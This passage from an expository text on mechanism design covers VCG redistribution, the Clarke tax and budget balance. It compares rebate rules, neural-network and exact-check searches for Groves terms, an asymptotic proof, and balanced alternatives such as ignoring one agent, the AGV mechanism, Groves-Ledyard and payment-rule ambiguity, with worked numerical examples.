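The alternating difference, the test for exact balance, shows why the designer has to accept such a trade. Let each agent report either 0 or 90. S is 90 if nobody or one agent wants the bridge, 180 if two do and 270 if all three do, so its alternating difference is 90 − 3 × 90 + 3 × 180 − 270 = 90. The total tax is the sum of the Groves terms, which cancel, minus 2S, so its own alternating difference is −180. If no total tax is negative, it follows that

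3 × (average total tax when one agent wants the bridge) + (total tax when all three do) ≥ 180.

The Clarke mechanism collects 60 in each of the three cases where only one agent wants the bridge, which accounts for the whole 180. The three-agent rule collects 30 in each of those cases and 90 when all three agents want it. If the taxes may never exceed a fraction L of S, the left-hand side is at most 3 × 90L + 270L = 540L. It must be at least 180, so L is at least 1/3. Therefore, no efficient and truthful rule without deficits can have a ratio above 2/3 with three agents, and the three-agent rule achieves 2/3.

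For larger groups, Naroditskiy and colleagues used a computer to look for the most restrictive sets of reports. They allowed only reports on a grid, which turns the search for the best Groves terms into a linear program. Only a few combinations of reports affected the bound, those in which every agent reports either 0 or 1/b of the cost, where b is half the number of agents, rounded down. Adding others never lowered it. The bound is 2/3 for four agents and 5/7 for five. In larger groups the unavoidable loss is roughly 0.8/√n of S, or about 8% with 100 agents. They conjectured that some rule reaches the bound for every n. If so, the best achievable ratio would approach 1 as the group grows, while Clarke's falls to zero.

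(Their printed formula gives 0.868 for six agents and 0.882 for ten, and later papers repeat these figures. They come from a wrong sign. The alternating difference for the same reports gives 0.722 and 0.778.)

Their three-agent rule computes each agent's Groves term from T, the total of the other two reports, and M, the higher of the two. For a bridge that costs 90,

h_i = 5/6 × max(T, 90) + 2/3 × max(T, 45) − 1/3 × max(M, 45) − 30.

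With reports of 70, 15 and 10, the three terms are 60, 75 and 78.3. Agent 1 pays 35, the same as under the Clarke mechanism, while agent 2 receives 5 and agent 3 receives 6.7. The rule is continuous and made up of four linear pieces. Naroditskiy and colleagues could not find the corresponding pieces for four agents.

### Estimating the tax from the others' reports

For larger groups, refunds can be set by a heuristic called sampling-based redistribution. An agent's refund can't depend on its own report, so the heuristic estimates the total Clarke tax without using that report.

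1. To estimate the tax for agent i, assume that agent i's report is equally likely to be any of the others' reports, and take the average total Clarke tax.
2. Pay agent i 1/n of this estimate.
3. The payments may now exceed the tax. Charge agent i 1/n of the largest deficit that any report by agent i could produce, given the others' reports. The charges always cover the actual deficit.

In the bridge example, the agents other than agent 1 report 15 and 10. If agent 1 reported either amount, nobody would be pivotal, so its estimate is 0. The agents other than agent 2 report 70 and 10. If agent 2 reported 70, there would be no tax, and if it reported 10, the tax would be 40, so its estimate is the average, 20. Agent 3's estimate, calculated the same way, is 15. The rule pays each agent a third of its estimate, 11.7 in all, before the charges in step 3.

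The rule of Naroditskiy and colleagues has a worst-case ratio of at least 0.333 with three agents, 0.354 with four, 0.360 with five and 0.394 with six. They stopped at six because the search for the worst reports grows exponentially with the number of agents. Random trials are a poor substitute for this search because they can miss the worst reports. In a million random sets of reports from ten agents, the lowest ratio was about 0.850 for their rule and 0.827 for the Clarke mechanism, but Clarke's true worst-case ratio is 0.1.

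### A guarantee of one half

Two computational methods later raised the ratio for four agents to 0.459 and then 0.600. A rule with a proven ratio for every group size came from Guo (2019), in *An Asymptotically Optimal VCG Redistribution Mechanism for the Public Project Problem*. The difficulty in a large group is that the Groves term is a function of n − 1 reports. Guo splits the problem into groups of three. For any three agents, add up the reports of everybody else. If that sum already covers the cost, the project goes ahead whatever the three report, and they owe nothing. If it doesn't, they face a smaller project that costs the remainder, and the designer applies an optimal three-agent rule to it. Averaging over all possible groups of three gives each agent's Groves term. The ratio is

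(n + 1)/(2n),

which is 0.625 with four agents, 0.55 with ten and close to 0.5 in large groups.

The same construction loses nothing when the reports add up to at least four times the cost, because any three agents can then drop out without affecting the decision. Guo concludes that if agents' values are independent draws from one distribution, the probability that the ratio is 1 approaches 1 as the group grows. With 20 agents and values uniform between 0 and the whole cost, that probability is at least 95%. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the average total is then ten times the cost, so probably nobody is pivotal and the Clarke mechanism would collect nothing either.

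Guo also gave a version whose worst-case ratio tends to 1, but only if every value is a fraction of the cost with a denominator no larger than some fixed K. Only totals below four times the cost matter. Each positive value is at least 1/K of the cost, so at most 4K agents can have one, and in a large group almost everyone reports 0. A rule that computes each agent's Groves term as if that agent had reported 0 uses the exact total for every agent who did.

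With K = 10, the guaranteed ratio is 0.553 for 10,000 agents, 0.953 for 100,000 and 0.995 for a million. These figures imply a loss of about 48K²/n. Guo considered the assumption mild because money comes in whole units, but if a project costs a million dollars and people value it in whole dollars, K is a million and the guarantee is useful only with about 48 trillion agents or more. Without the assumption, the rule can do far worse than the Clarke mechanism. If each of n agents values the project at 1/n of its cost, the rule collects nearly three times S.

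### Neural networks and exact checks

The next attempts trained neural networks to choose the Groves terms, as Manisha and colleagues had done for auctions. Wang, Zuo and Guo (2022), in *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks*, found that training on random reports fails badly for public projects. A network they trained this way for ten agents seemed to have a ratio of 0.896 on fresh random reports. They then trained a second network to look for reports on which the first did badly, and it found some that produced a deficit of about six times S. Random reports almost never include the difficult cases, such as a single agent who wants the project and nine who don't. Wang and colleagues obtained better rules by training the two networks against each other, but the second network can still miss reports that produce a deficit.

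Guo (2023) replaced the search with an exact calculation in *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. The networks are made of units that output either zero or a linear function of their inputs, so the total tax is a piecewise linear function of the reports. A mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables may only be 0 or 1, can therefore find the reports with the largest deficit and those with the largest loss. Guo added these reports to the training data and repeated the process. The maximum remaining deficit is known at the end, and a fixed charge on every agent covers it.

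The program needs one yes-or-no variable for every unit and every agent, so the network has to be tiny, and tiny networks rarely train well from a random start. Guo therefore trains a larger network, removes the least important units until few remain, and continues with exact checks. If the result is poor, he restores the original network and prunes it again, this time including the reports on which the earlier attempt failed.

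For four agents, a network with five units has a ratio within 0.0001 of the upper bound of 2/3. For five agents, one with 20 units comes equally close to 5/7. So the bounds are attainable there, up to rounding. For three agents, two units are enough, and they give a simpler optimal rule than the one from 2012. If x is the lower of the other two reports and y the higher, and the bridge costs 90, then

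h_i = 60 + 2/3 × max(x + y − 90, 0) + 1/6 × max(5x + 3y − 180, 0).

At reports of 70, 15 and 10, this rule collects 20.8 instead of 23.3. The two rules give the same result whenever every report is 0 or 90, and the upper bound comes from those cases.

| Agents | Clarke | Sampling rule | Guo's 2019 rule | Best network | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
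| 4 | 0.250 | 0.354 | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.360 | 0.600 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.394 | 0.583 | 0.715 | 0.722 |
| 7 | 0.143 | | 0.571 | 0.713 | 0.748 |
| 10 | 0.100 | | 0.550 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

With the corrected bound, the network for six agents is also nearly optimal, although Guo reported a gap of 0.15. Networks for larger groups fall short of the bound. With 20 agents, the exact check can handle only six units, and the network's ratio is about 0.55, slightly better than the 2019 rule's. As the group grows, the networks' ratios in the table fall while the upper bound rises, which is the opposite of what the conjecture would suggest.

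### A proof that the ratio tends to 1

In October 2026, Guo settled the question for large groups with *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, which constructs a rule whose worst-case ratio approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. The rule works for values of any kind, without the limit on denominators.

Let s be the total of all the reports and g the shortfall, the amount by which s falls short of the cost, or zero if it doesn't. Then S = s + g. Suppose the designer could set

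h_i = the others' total + (n − 1)/n × g.

If the designer could use g in each agent's Groves term, the terms would add up to exactly (n − 1)S and the taxes would balance. The designer can't, because g depends on agent i's own report. But the others' reports give an estimate of g, which the rest of the construction improves.

One way to estimate the shortfall is to replace agent i's report, as in the sampling rule, with one of the reports chosen at random, and average the resulting shortfall over all choices. For simplicity, Guo at first draws from all n reports, including agent i's, which a real rule may not do. Averaged over the agents, the estimate is then the expected shortfall after a "trade", which replaces one randomly chosen report in the total with a second random draw from the same reports. In the bridge example, the total s is 95 and the true shortfall is 0. Of the nine equally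 likely trades, replacing 70 by 15 creates a shortfall of 50, replacing 70 by 10 creates one of 55, and the others create none. The estimate is therefore 105/9, or about 11.7.

The error is the true shortfall minus the estimate. The designer needs only the unknown total to calculate this error. The designer can therefore estimate it in the same way as the shortfall, by filling in the missing report, and add the result to the first estimate. In the example, this lowers the estimate from 11.7 to 4.9.

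**Repeat.** The corrected estimate has an error too, which is again a known function of the unknown total. After m rounds, Guo proves, the error is at most

s / (n × H_m), where H_m = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

The factor s/n, the average report, is needed because the total tax multiplies the error by n − 1, so an error that shrank only in proportion to 1/n would still cost the group a fixed share of S. H_m grows without limit, though very slowly, so the loss eventually falls below any level the designer chooses.

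The proof of this bound uses complex analysis. As the total rises, the shortfall falls linearly until the total reaches the cost, then stays constant. As a function of the total, the shortfall is therefore a straight line plus a mixture of cosine waves of every frequency u, with weights proportional to 1/u². Averaging over trades leaves the straight line unchanged, because a trade is equally likely to raise or lower the total by any given amount. Averaging multiplies the wave of frequency u by a number q(u) between 0 and 1. Each round of correction therefore multiplies what remains of that wave by 1 − q(u), and m rounds multiply it by (1 − q(u))^m.

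Waves for which q(u) is close to 0 hardly shrink, so Guo has to show that they don't carry much weight. Two inequalities do this:

- (1 − q)^m is at most −log q / H_m. This follows from the series −log q = (1 − q) + (1 − q)²/2 + (1 − q)³/3 + …, in which each of the first m powers of 1 − q is at least (1 − q)^m.
- The integral of −log q(u)/u² over all positive frequencies, divided by π, is at most s/n.

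Together they give the bound. The second inequality is the hard one to prove. Here q(u) is the squared size of the average of e^(iuθ_j) over all the reports θ_j, where i is the square root of −1. This average is also defined for complex u, and because no report is negative, its size is at most 1 in the upper half of the complex plane. The Poisson-Jensen inequality, a classical result, limits how close to zero such a function can be along the real line.

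**Use only the others' reports.** The actual rule must draw from the n − 1 reports of the other agents. Each draw from the full list would hit agent i's own report with probability 1/n, so the switch changes little per draw. But the estimate adds and subtracts up to about 2^m averages, and the changes may accumulate. Guo shows that they add at most 4m2^m/n average reports to the error. The total error is then at most b average reports, where

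b = 1/H_m + 4m2^m/n.

**Cover the deficit.** The estimate may be too low, in which case the taxes run a deficit of at most (n − 1)/n × b × s. The designer charges each agent b/n times the others' total. Added up over the agents, these charges come to exactly that amount, and no agent can change its own. If the estimate was too high instead, the charges come on top of a surplus of up to the same size. The total tax therefore lies between 0 and 2bS, and the worst-case ratio is at least

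1 − 2b = 1 − 2(1/H_m + 4m2^m/n).

More rounds lower the first term in b but raise the second, so the best m depends on n. For 100,000 agents, the best m is 7. Then 1/H_m is 0.386 and 4m2^m/n is 0.036, which guarantees a ratio of about 0.16. The guarantee is positive only above roughly 10,300 agents. It would be about 0.43 with eight billion agents, and it passes 1/2, which the 2019 rule already guarantees, only at around 150 trillion. The rule is therefore not yet useful for actual groups, and Guo presents it as an answer to the question of principle that Naroditskiy and colleagues raised in 2012. He discloses that OpenAI's Codex, running the model GPT-6 Astra, found the construction and a first proof that was not human-readable. He says he rewrote the proof with AI assistance in more than twenty passes and checked it line by line.

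The guarantee can probably be improved a lot. For 100,000 agents, the known upper bound on the ratio allows a loss as small as 0.25%, while the guarantee only limits the loss to 84%. Guo attributes the slow rate mainly to the factor 2^m, which comes from a crude estimate of how the changes accumulate. If a polynomial in m could replace this factor, the designer could use many more rounds.

The taxes are also hard to compute. Listing every combination of draws for 100,000 agents and seven rounds would take about 10^71 operations. The designer can instead average a manageable random sample of them. Telling the truth is still each agent's best report whatever the draws are, but because of sampling error, the rule avoids a deficit only on average. For six or more agents, nobody has yet proved what the best possible ratio is.

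## Balancing the books exactly, and what has to be given up

Rebates can return most of the surplus, but in most auctions and yes-or-no projects no efficient and truthful mechanism balances the budget for every set of reports. Even a small leftover can cause harm, because whoever receives it gains from making it larger. Faltings (2006), in *Budget Balance in Social Choice*, gives the example of an airport with four airlines that value a runway slot at 10, 8, 3 and 1. If the airport auctions two slots, each winner pays 3 and the airport earns 6. If it closes a runway and auctions only one slot, the winner pays 8, so an airport that keeps the money earns more by offering fewer slots.

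To keep all the money within the group, the designer has to give up either some efficiency or some of the strength of truthfulness.

### Ignoring one agent

Exact balance is easy if one member of the group has nothing to report, because that member can receive all the taxes. The method in Faltings (2005), *A Budget-balanced, Incentive-compatible Scheme for Social Choice*, creates such a member:

1. Choose one agent at random, without looking at the reports.
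2. Make the best decision for the other agents and charge them the Clarke taxes that they would owe if the ignored agent did not exist.
3. Pay those taxes to the ignored agent.

The ignored agent's report affects nothing, so it has no reason to lie. The others face an ordinary Clarke mechanism. For the object with values of 10, 7 and 4, the possible results are:

| Ignored agent | Winner | Payment | Utility of agent 1 | Utility of agent 2 | Utility of agent 3 | Total |
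|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | 4 to agent 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Agent 2 | Agent 1 | 4 to agent 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent 3 | Agent 1 | 7 to agent 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Average | | | 4.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 9 |

The agents keep 9 on average, compared with 3 under the Clarke mechanism and 8 under the Bailey-Cavallo rule. In the airline example they keep 15 of a possible 18, compared with 12 if the airport keeps the auction revenue.

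With one object, the method loses value only when it ignores the highest bidder, which happens with probability 1/n. The expected loss is 1/n of the gap between the two highest values. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, that gap averages 1/(n + 1), so the loss averages 1/(n(n + 1)), half of what the Bailey-Cavallo rule leaves over. With up to seven bidders, the method also loses less than the best linear rebate rule. With eight or more, the linear rule loses less, and with ten the average loss is 0.009 for the ignored-agent method and 0.004 for the linear rule.

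The method isn't limited to auctions. In *Budget-Balanced and Nearly Efficient Randomized Mechanisms*, Guo, Naroditskiy and colleagues prove that if every agent values every decision at zero or more, the expected total value is at least (n − 1)/n of S. When the designer ignores agent i, the others get at least what the efficient decision would give them, and that amount is S minus agent i's value for the efficient decision. Adding this up over all n agents gives at least (n − 1)S, and each agent is ignored with probability 1/n.

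In the bridge example, S is 95 if an unspent cost share counts as value. If the designer ignores agent 1, the other two don't want the bridge, and the total is 90. If the designer ignores agent 2 or agent 3, agent 1 outweighs the remaining opponent and pays the ignored agent an amount equal to that opponent's net loss, and the total is 95. The average is 93.3, or 98% of S, while the Clarke mechanism leaves 63%. With three agents, the method guarantees 2/3 of S, the most that any efficient and truthful rule without deficits can guarantee. With four agents it guarantees 3/4, while no such rule can guarantee more than 2/3. These guarantees are averages over the random draw, however, and one unlucky draw can lose nearly everything, as when the designer ignores the only person who wants a very valuable project.

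Guo and colleagues raise the guarantee for public projects to n/(n + 1) by sometimes building without asking anyone. With probability 1/(n + 1) the designer builds regardless of the reports. Otherwise, the designer ignores a random agent and builds only if the others' values cover the whole cost. To see where the probability comes from, call it p and consider two bad cases:

- If nobody has any use for the project, building it wastes the whole cost, so the expected ratio is 1 − p.
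- If one agent values the project enormously and the others don't want it, the group loses nearly everything when it ignores that agent and doesn't build. The expected ratio is then close to 1 − (1 − p)/n.

The two are equal when p = 1/(n + 1). Guo and colleagues prove that no other mixture of rules of this type guarantees more.

The ignored agent may receive a large sum by luck. Faltings's patent, *Social choice determination systems and methods*, describes a version with average payments, in which each agent pays every other agent 1/n of the Clarke tax it would owe if the designer ignored that other agent. In the object example, agent 1 pays 2.33 more than it receives, agent 3 receives 2.33, and agent 2 breaks even. The random draw still determines who gets the object, so in one case out of three agent 1 pays 2.33 without getting it. Guo and colleagues show that reporting truthfully is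 then best only on average over the draw, before the agents know its result. This version therefore relies on agents being risk-neutral.

Ignoring one agent creates another problem when the group makes many linked decisions at once. For example, an airline ignored in the allocation of every slot at every airport could end up without any flights. Faltings suggests ignoring different agents in different parts of the problem, so that an agent can receive the taxes from a part that its own reports don't influence.

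### Giving the object to the wrong bidder less often

*Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* traces the ignored-agent method to Green and Laffont (1979) and examines whether a balanced rule can make fewer mistakes. It studies rules that give the object to the highest bidder with probability π_1, the second-highest with π_2, and so on, whatever the size of the bids. The ignored-agent method is the rule with π_1 = 1 − 1/n and π_2 = 1/n.

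The alternating difference shows which of these rules can balance. Suppose that m of the n agents bid 1 and the rest bid 0. The m high bidders share the probability π_1 + … + π_m equally. If one of them had bid anything between 0 and 1, it would have ranked mth and won with probability π_m. Truthfulness therefore sets each high bidder's tax at its chance of winning minus π_m, apart from a term that ignores its own bid. The total tax, without those terms, is

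π_1 + … + π_m − mπ_m.

For the taxes to balance, the alternating difference of this total must be zero. That condition simplifies to

π_1 − (n − 1)π_2 + C(n − 1, 2)π_3 − C(n − 1, 3)π_4 + … = 0,

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The paper proves that this condition is also sufficient for a rule that treats equal bidders alike. The efficient rule has π_1 = 1 and all the others zero, so it fails for every n. With two agents, the condition requires π_1 = π_2, so the only balanced rule of this kind is a free lottery. With three, the rule that favours the highest bidder most is 2/3, 1/3, 0, which is the ignored-agent method.

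Larger groups can do better by spreading the mistakes over several bidders. If the bidders ranked 2 to ℓ each win with the same probability, and ℓ is even, the condition gives

π_2 = 1/(C(n − 2, ℓ − 1) + ℓ).

The highest bidder wins with the remaining probability. For ten bidders the best choice is ℓ = 4, so π_2 is 1/60 and the highest bidder wins 95% of the time, compared with 90% under the ignored-agent method. With 14 bidders, the highest bidder wins 99.4% of the time, which the ignored-agent method would need more than 100 bidders to match. Losing bidders never pay under the best rule.

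The probability that the highest bidder wins measures efficiency in the worst case, when everyone else values the object at zero, but it can be misleading about average efficiency. The new rule gives the object to the wrong bidder less often than the ignored-agent method, but its mistakes are sometimes larger because the object may go to the third- or fourth-highest bidder. With uniform values, the ignored-agent method loses less on average with nine bidders, the two lose the same with ten, and the new rule loses less with eleven or more. Even then, balancing the budget exactly can lose more than leaving a small surplus unreturned. With 14 bidders and values between 0 and 1, the new rule loses 0.0013 on average, while the best linear rebate rule leaves only 0.0003 unreturned.

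### A fixed price for two agents

With two agents and one object, a free lottery is a poor rule, but a designer who treats the agents differently can improve on it. Drexl and Kleiner (2015), in *Optimal private good allocation*, look for the rule that leaves two agents the most on average, among all truthful rules that avoid deficits, don't use a random draw and never make anyone worse off than getting nothing. They don't require efficiency or balance. The best rule always turns out to balance, and it takes one of two forms:

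- In a **posted-price rule**, agent 1 gets the object unless both agents agree to trade it at a fixed price.
- In an **option rule**, agent 1 gets the object unless agent 2 chooses to buy it from agent 1 at a fixed price, whether agent 1 likes that price or not.

If both values are uniform between 0 and 100, the best price is 50 in each case, and the two rules do equally well. Under the option rule, agent 2 buys half the time and values the object at 75 on average when buying. Otherwise agent 1 keeps the object, which is worth 50 to them on average. The total averages 62.5, or 94% of the 66.7 that the efficient decision would create. The Clarke mechanism, which is the best Groves mechanism for two agents here, leaves them 33.3 after taxes. Always giving the object to agent 1 would leave 50. In Drexl and Kleiner's simulations with various distributions, the best simple rule achieved 92% of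 the maximum on average.

Their theorem assumes that the distributions have increasing hazard rates. The hazard rate at x is the likelihood that a value lies just above x, given that it is at least x. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions meet the condition, but a distribution in which a few people have extremely high values may not. For a sale between an owner and a buyer, they prove without this assumption that posted prices are best.

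### A vote for a committee

For yes-or-no decisions, the best rule may be an ordinary vote. In *Why Voting?*, Drexl and Kleiner study committees whose members may pay taxes, and count money that leaves the committee as a loss. They consider truthful rules that never run a deficit, use no random draws, treat all members alike and give nobody a reason to abstain. Any such rule must send all the taxes it collects outside the committee.

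The proof resembles the one for a bridge with equal cost shares. Suppose the proposal passes when agent i reports a valuation of zero. If agent i instead copies the report of the strongest supporter among the others, the proposal still passes and agent i isn't pivotal. The strongest supporter made the same report, so neither it nor any weaker supporter is pivotal. Nobody pays a tax, so there is no money for a rebate. Agent i's rebate can't depend on its own report, so the rebate must be zero whatever agent i reports. If the proposal fails when agent i reports zero, the same argument applies with agent i copying the strongest opponent.

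A rule in this class therefore balances only if it never charges anyone. Without charges, anyone could freely exaggerate how strongly they feel, so a truthful rule can depend only on the number of supporters. A committee that requires balance is left with qualified majority voting, which passes a proposal if at least k members support it.

Drexl and Kleiner then show that if valuations are independent and have increasing hazard rates on both sides of zero, the best vote also leaves the members with more on average than any rule that uses taxes. If supporters gain g on average and opponents lose l, the best threshold is

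k = n × l/(g + l),

rounded up. If supporters of the bridge typically gained 40 and opponents typically lost 17.5, k would be 0.9 for three agents, and a single yes vote would be enough. The group would then build the bridge in the example. Simple majority voting would reject it.

For two members with valuations uniform between −3 and 3, the best possible decision is worth 1 on average. The Clarke mechanism leaves the members with 0.5 after taxes, and a vote that requires unanimity leaves them with 0.75. With four members, the best possible decision is worth 1.4, the best vote leaves 1.125, and the ignored-agent method leaves 1.219. The ignored-agent method can do better than the best vote because it uses a random draw or treats one member differently, both of which Drexl and Kleiner exclude from their main result.

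Voting loses its advantage when the strength of people's feelings matters more. If hazard rates are decreasing, so that a few members may care intensely, the Clarke mechanism is the best rule in this class. It also does better than voting in large groups when the committee could be in either of two situations with the same expected number of opponents, but the average valuation is positive in one and negative in the other. The committee can distinguish these situations from reported valuations but not from a vote count.

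### Destroying objects to save money

Sometimes a group keeps more value by destroying an object, although this doesn't by itself balance the books. Suppose there are two identical objects and three agents who each value one at 10. Under the Clarke mechanism, two agents win and pay 10 each. No rebate is possible because there is only one more bidder than there are objects, so the agents keep none of the 20 in value they create. If the designer destroys one object and auctions the other with Bailey-Cavallo rebates, the winner pays 10 and the rebates return all of it, so the agents keep 10 in total.

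Destruction helps only when the values are close together. With values of 10, 7 and 4, for example, the agents keep 9 if the designer auctions both objects and 8 if the designer destroys one. Drexl and Kleiner describe rules that destroy a random number of objects, and a deterministic rule that uses the reports to decide whether to destroy any. As the group grows, the share of the best total value that the deterministic rule guarantees approaches 88%.

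In this example, a designer who accepts a lottery can do better by ignoring one agent at random and giving each of the others an object for free. The agents then keep 20 in total if each has a value of 10, and 14 on average if their values are 10, 7 and 4. Drexl and Kleiner also mention a variant by Guo and Conitzer that randomly divides the agents and the objects into two groups. Each group allocates its own objects efficiently and pays its taxes to the other group.

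### Truth that is best only on average

A designer can keep the efficient decision and balance the books by requiring only that telling the truth be best for each person on average when the others are truthful (Bayesian incentive compatibility). In 1979 Kenneth Arrow and, independently, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published an efficient mechanism of this kind that always balances, known as the expected-externality or AGV mechanism.

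With every Groves term at zero, a Groves mechanism pays agent i the others' reported value of the chosen decision. The others can't fund that payment without gaining a reason to lie, because the size of the payment depends on their reports. The expected-externality mechanism replaces it with an average. Let e_i(θ_i) be the expected value of the efficient decision to the other agents when agent i reports θ_i, averaged over all the types the others might have. This amount depends only on agent i's report, so the others can pay it in equal shares without affecting their own incentives. Agent i's tax is

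t_i = (the sum of e_j(θ_j) over the other agents j)/(n − 1) − e_i(θ_i).

Each e_i appears in one tax with a minus sign and in the other n − 1 taxes with a weight of 1/(n − 1), so the taxes add up to zero for every set of reports. If the others are truthful, agent i's expected utility is its own expected value for the decision, plus the others' expected value, minus a term that agent i's report can't change. Agent i therefore wants the decision with the highest expected total, and a truthful report leads the rule to choose it.

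Suppose two bidders have values that are uniform between 0 and 1. If agent 1 reports θ_1, agent 2 wins when its value is higher, so

e_1(θ_1) = the integral of x from θ_1 to 1 = (1 − θ_1²)/2.

The same formula gives e_2, and agent 1's tax is

t_1 = e_2(θ_2) − e_1(θ_1) = (θ_1² − θ_2²)/2.

If the values are 0.8 and 0.4, agent 1 wins the object and pays 0.24 to agent 2. They end up with 0.56 and 0.24, which add up to 0.8. Under the Clarke mechanism, agent 1 would pay 0.4, and the two would keep a total of 0.4.

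To check the incentive, suppose that agent 1 has value v and reports m. It wins with probability m, so its expected utility is vm − m²/2 plus a constant. This is highest at m = v. But the probability of winning is m only if agent 2 is truthful and its value really is uniform:

- Suppose agent 2 always reports half its value. Agent 1 then wins with probability 2m for reports up to 0.5, so an agent 1 with a value of 0.2 does best to report 0.4.
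- Suppose agent 2 is truthful but tends to have higher values than the designer thought, so that its value is below m with probability m². Agent 1's expected utility is then m²(v − 1/2) plus a constant. It should report 1 if its value is above 0.5 and 0 if its value is below.

A small mistake about the distribution can therefore turn a truthful mechanism into one that rewards extreme lies. The designer needs the correct distribution to calculate the taxes, and the agents must hold the same beliefs about it and expect each other to be truthful. The types must also be independent. Otherwise, agent i's type would change its expectations about the others, while the designer's average would stay the same.

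The mechanism can also charge losers. With three bidders whose values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, agent 2 loses and pays 0.098. Some types may also refuse to join, so the mechanism doesn't contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem.

*From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) gives an example of a further weakness, which is that two agents can gain together when one of them lies. Three agents each gain 10 or lose 6 from a project, with equal probability, so the project is worthwhile if at least two of them gain. Suppose that agent 1 would lose 6 and agent 2 would gain 10, but agent 1 also claims to gain 10. The lie raises the pair's combined utility from 1 to 6 if agent 3 loses, and from 3 to 4 if agent 3 gains. In the first case, the project goes ahead only because of the lie, and it lowers the group's total utility by 2.

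Csóka's alternative also balances the budget but gives agents more protection. It processes the reports one at a time. When a report changes what another agent can expect from the decision, that agent pays the reporting agent any increase, and the reporting agent compensates it for any decrease. In the example, a truthful agent gets 3 on average over its own two possible types, whatever the others report. Under the expected-externality mechanism, that average is 1 if the others' reports agree and 5 if they differ. Because the three agents' guarantees add up to the highest possible expected total, a group can't gain by lying together if the rest are truthful. The payments depend on expected values, so the mechanism still needs the correct distribution.

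### Nash equilibrium

A designer without a distribution can instead require only a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's message is the best one given the messages the others actually send. Groves and Ledyard showed in 1977 that a mechanism for public goods can have Pareto optimal Nash equilibria (recounted in Laffont and Maskin, 1982, *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments*).

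In the Groves-Ledyard mechanism, agents don't report their valuations. Each sends a number m_i, and the quantity of the public good is the sum of these numbers. Each agent pays an equal share of the cost plus

(γ/2) × [(n − 1)/n × (m_i − the average of the others' numbers)² − the variance of the others' numbers].

The designer chooses the positive constant γ. The first term in the brackets penalises an agent for sending a number far from the others', and the second returns money when the others' numbers differ from one another. If there are at least three agents and the variance is computed by dividing by n − 2, the extra payments add up to zero whatever numbers the agents send.

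Archie, Betty and Veronica are planning a party that costs nothing, and their ideal numbers of guests are 20, 40 and 60. In equilibrium Archie can't gain by slightly changing the number he sends, so one more guest must be worth γ times the gap between that number and the average of all three (his number minus the average). The same is true of the others. The gaps add up to zero, so one more guest is worth nothing to the group, and the number of guests is efficient. With γ = 10, the three send 11.3, 13.3 and 15.3, which add up to 40. Archie and Veronica pay 20 each, and Betty receives 40.

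This mechanism's weakness is that the three may not reach the equilibrium. If Veronica sent 25.3 instead of 15.3, Archie's best number would be 14.4 instead of 11.3. In a Groves mechanism he could work out his best message from his own preferences, but here he has to know or guess the others' numbers, and the group makes the efficient decision only if all three guesses are right. Repeated rounds of adjustment might lead them to an equilibrium, but someone who expects further rounds may send a misleading number to influence the others.

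For a public good in variable quantity and quasilinear utility, Laffont and Maskin find that, under some regularity conditions, Nash equilibrium and dominant strategies allow the same decision rules but different transfers. The efficient decision is available either way, but a designer who settles for Nash equilibrium can use payments that a truthful mechanism couldn't, including the ones that balance the budget here.

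### Leaving agents unsure which rule applies

Odahara (2026), in *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, keeps both the efficient decision and the Clarke taxes as each agent perceives them, but makes the agents uncertain about what they will actually pay. The designer publishes several payment rules before the agents report. An outside event that nobody can influence then determines which one applies. For the object example, two rules are enough:

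| | Clarke tax | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | −3.5 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | −3.5 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Rule A charges agent 1 its Clarke tax and splits it equally between agents 2 and 3. Rule B charges agents 2 and 3 their Clarke taxes and gives the total to agent 1. The designer assigns these roles by name, not by rank, so they stay the same whoever wins. Both rules balance the budget at every set of reports. Whatever the reports are, each agent pays exactly its Clarke tax under whichever rule is worse for it.

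The mechanism is truthful if each agent judges a report only by the worst payment that might result. Economists call this max-min behaviour and use it to model cautious people who face unknown probabilities. The worst case is rule A for agent 1 and rule B for agents 2 and 3. Their worst-case taxes add up to 7, even though the taxes under each rule sum to zero.

This depends on an extreme assumption about agents' attitudes to uncertainty, and a small departure from it removes the incentive to bid truthfully. Suppose agent 2 raises its losing bid from 7 to 9. If agent 1 still wins, agent 2 still pays nothing under rule B but receives 4.5 instead of 3.5 under rule A. An agent that cares only about the worst case is indifferent. One that gives rule A any positive probability expects to gain by exaggerating, as long as it is sure of losing. With a known fair coin, the average gain is 0.5. Odahara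 acknowledges this dependence on agents' attitudes.

Odahara also proves that known probabilities make the method impossible. If all agents agree on the probabilities, their expected taxes sum to the expected total tax, which is zero under balanced rules and so can't equal the 7 that the Clarke mechanism collects. A group that used the method every week could learn how often each rule applied. Agents could also undermine the method by insuring each other against the choice of rule.

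The method still works when the agents partly know the rules' probabilities, but the payments are larger. Suppose there are three rules and the agents know that each has a probability of at least 4/15, so that only a fifth of the total probability is uncertain. Under Odahara's formula, one rule then charges agent 1 a payment of 16.3 for an object it values at 10. More generally, the agents' highest possible payments must add up to the Clarke total divided by the uncertain fraction, however many rules there are. In this example, that sum is 35.

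The designer can also adjust the rules for agents who give some weight to the best case, provided their weight on the worst case is above 1/n. But the adjustment must match the agents' actual attitudes, which the designer has no obvious way to learn. Odahara recommends ordinary rebates as the more robust choice wherever an outsider may keep the remainder. In this example, the Bailey-Cavallo rule returns 5 of the 7 without any assumption about ambiguity.

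### The methods compared

All the methods in the table balance exactly.

| Method | Decision | When the truth is the best report | Information required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring one agent | Expected total at least (n − 1)/n of S if no valuation is negative | Always | None about values |
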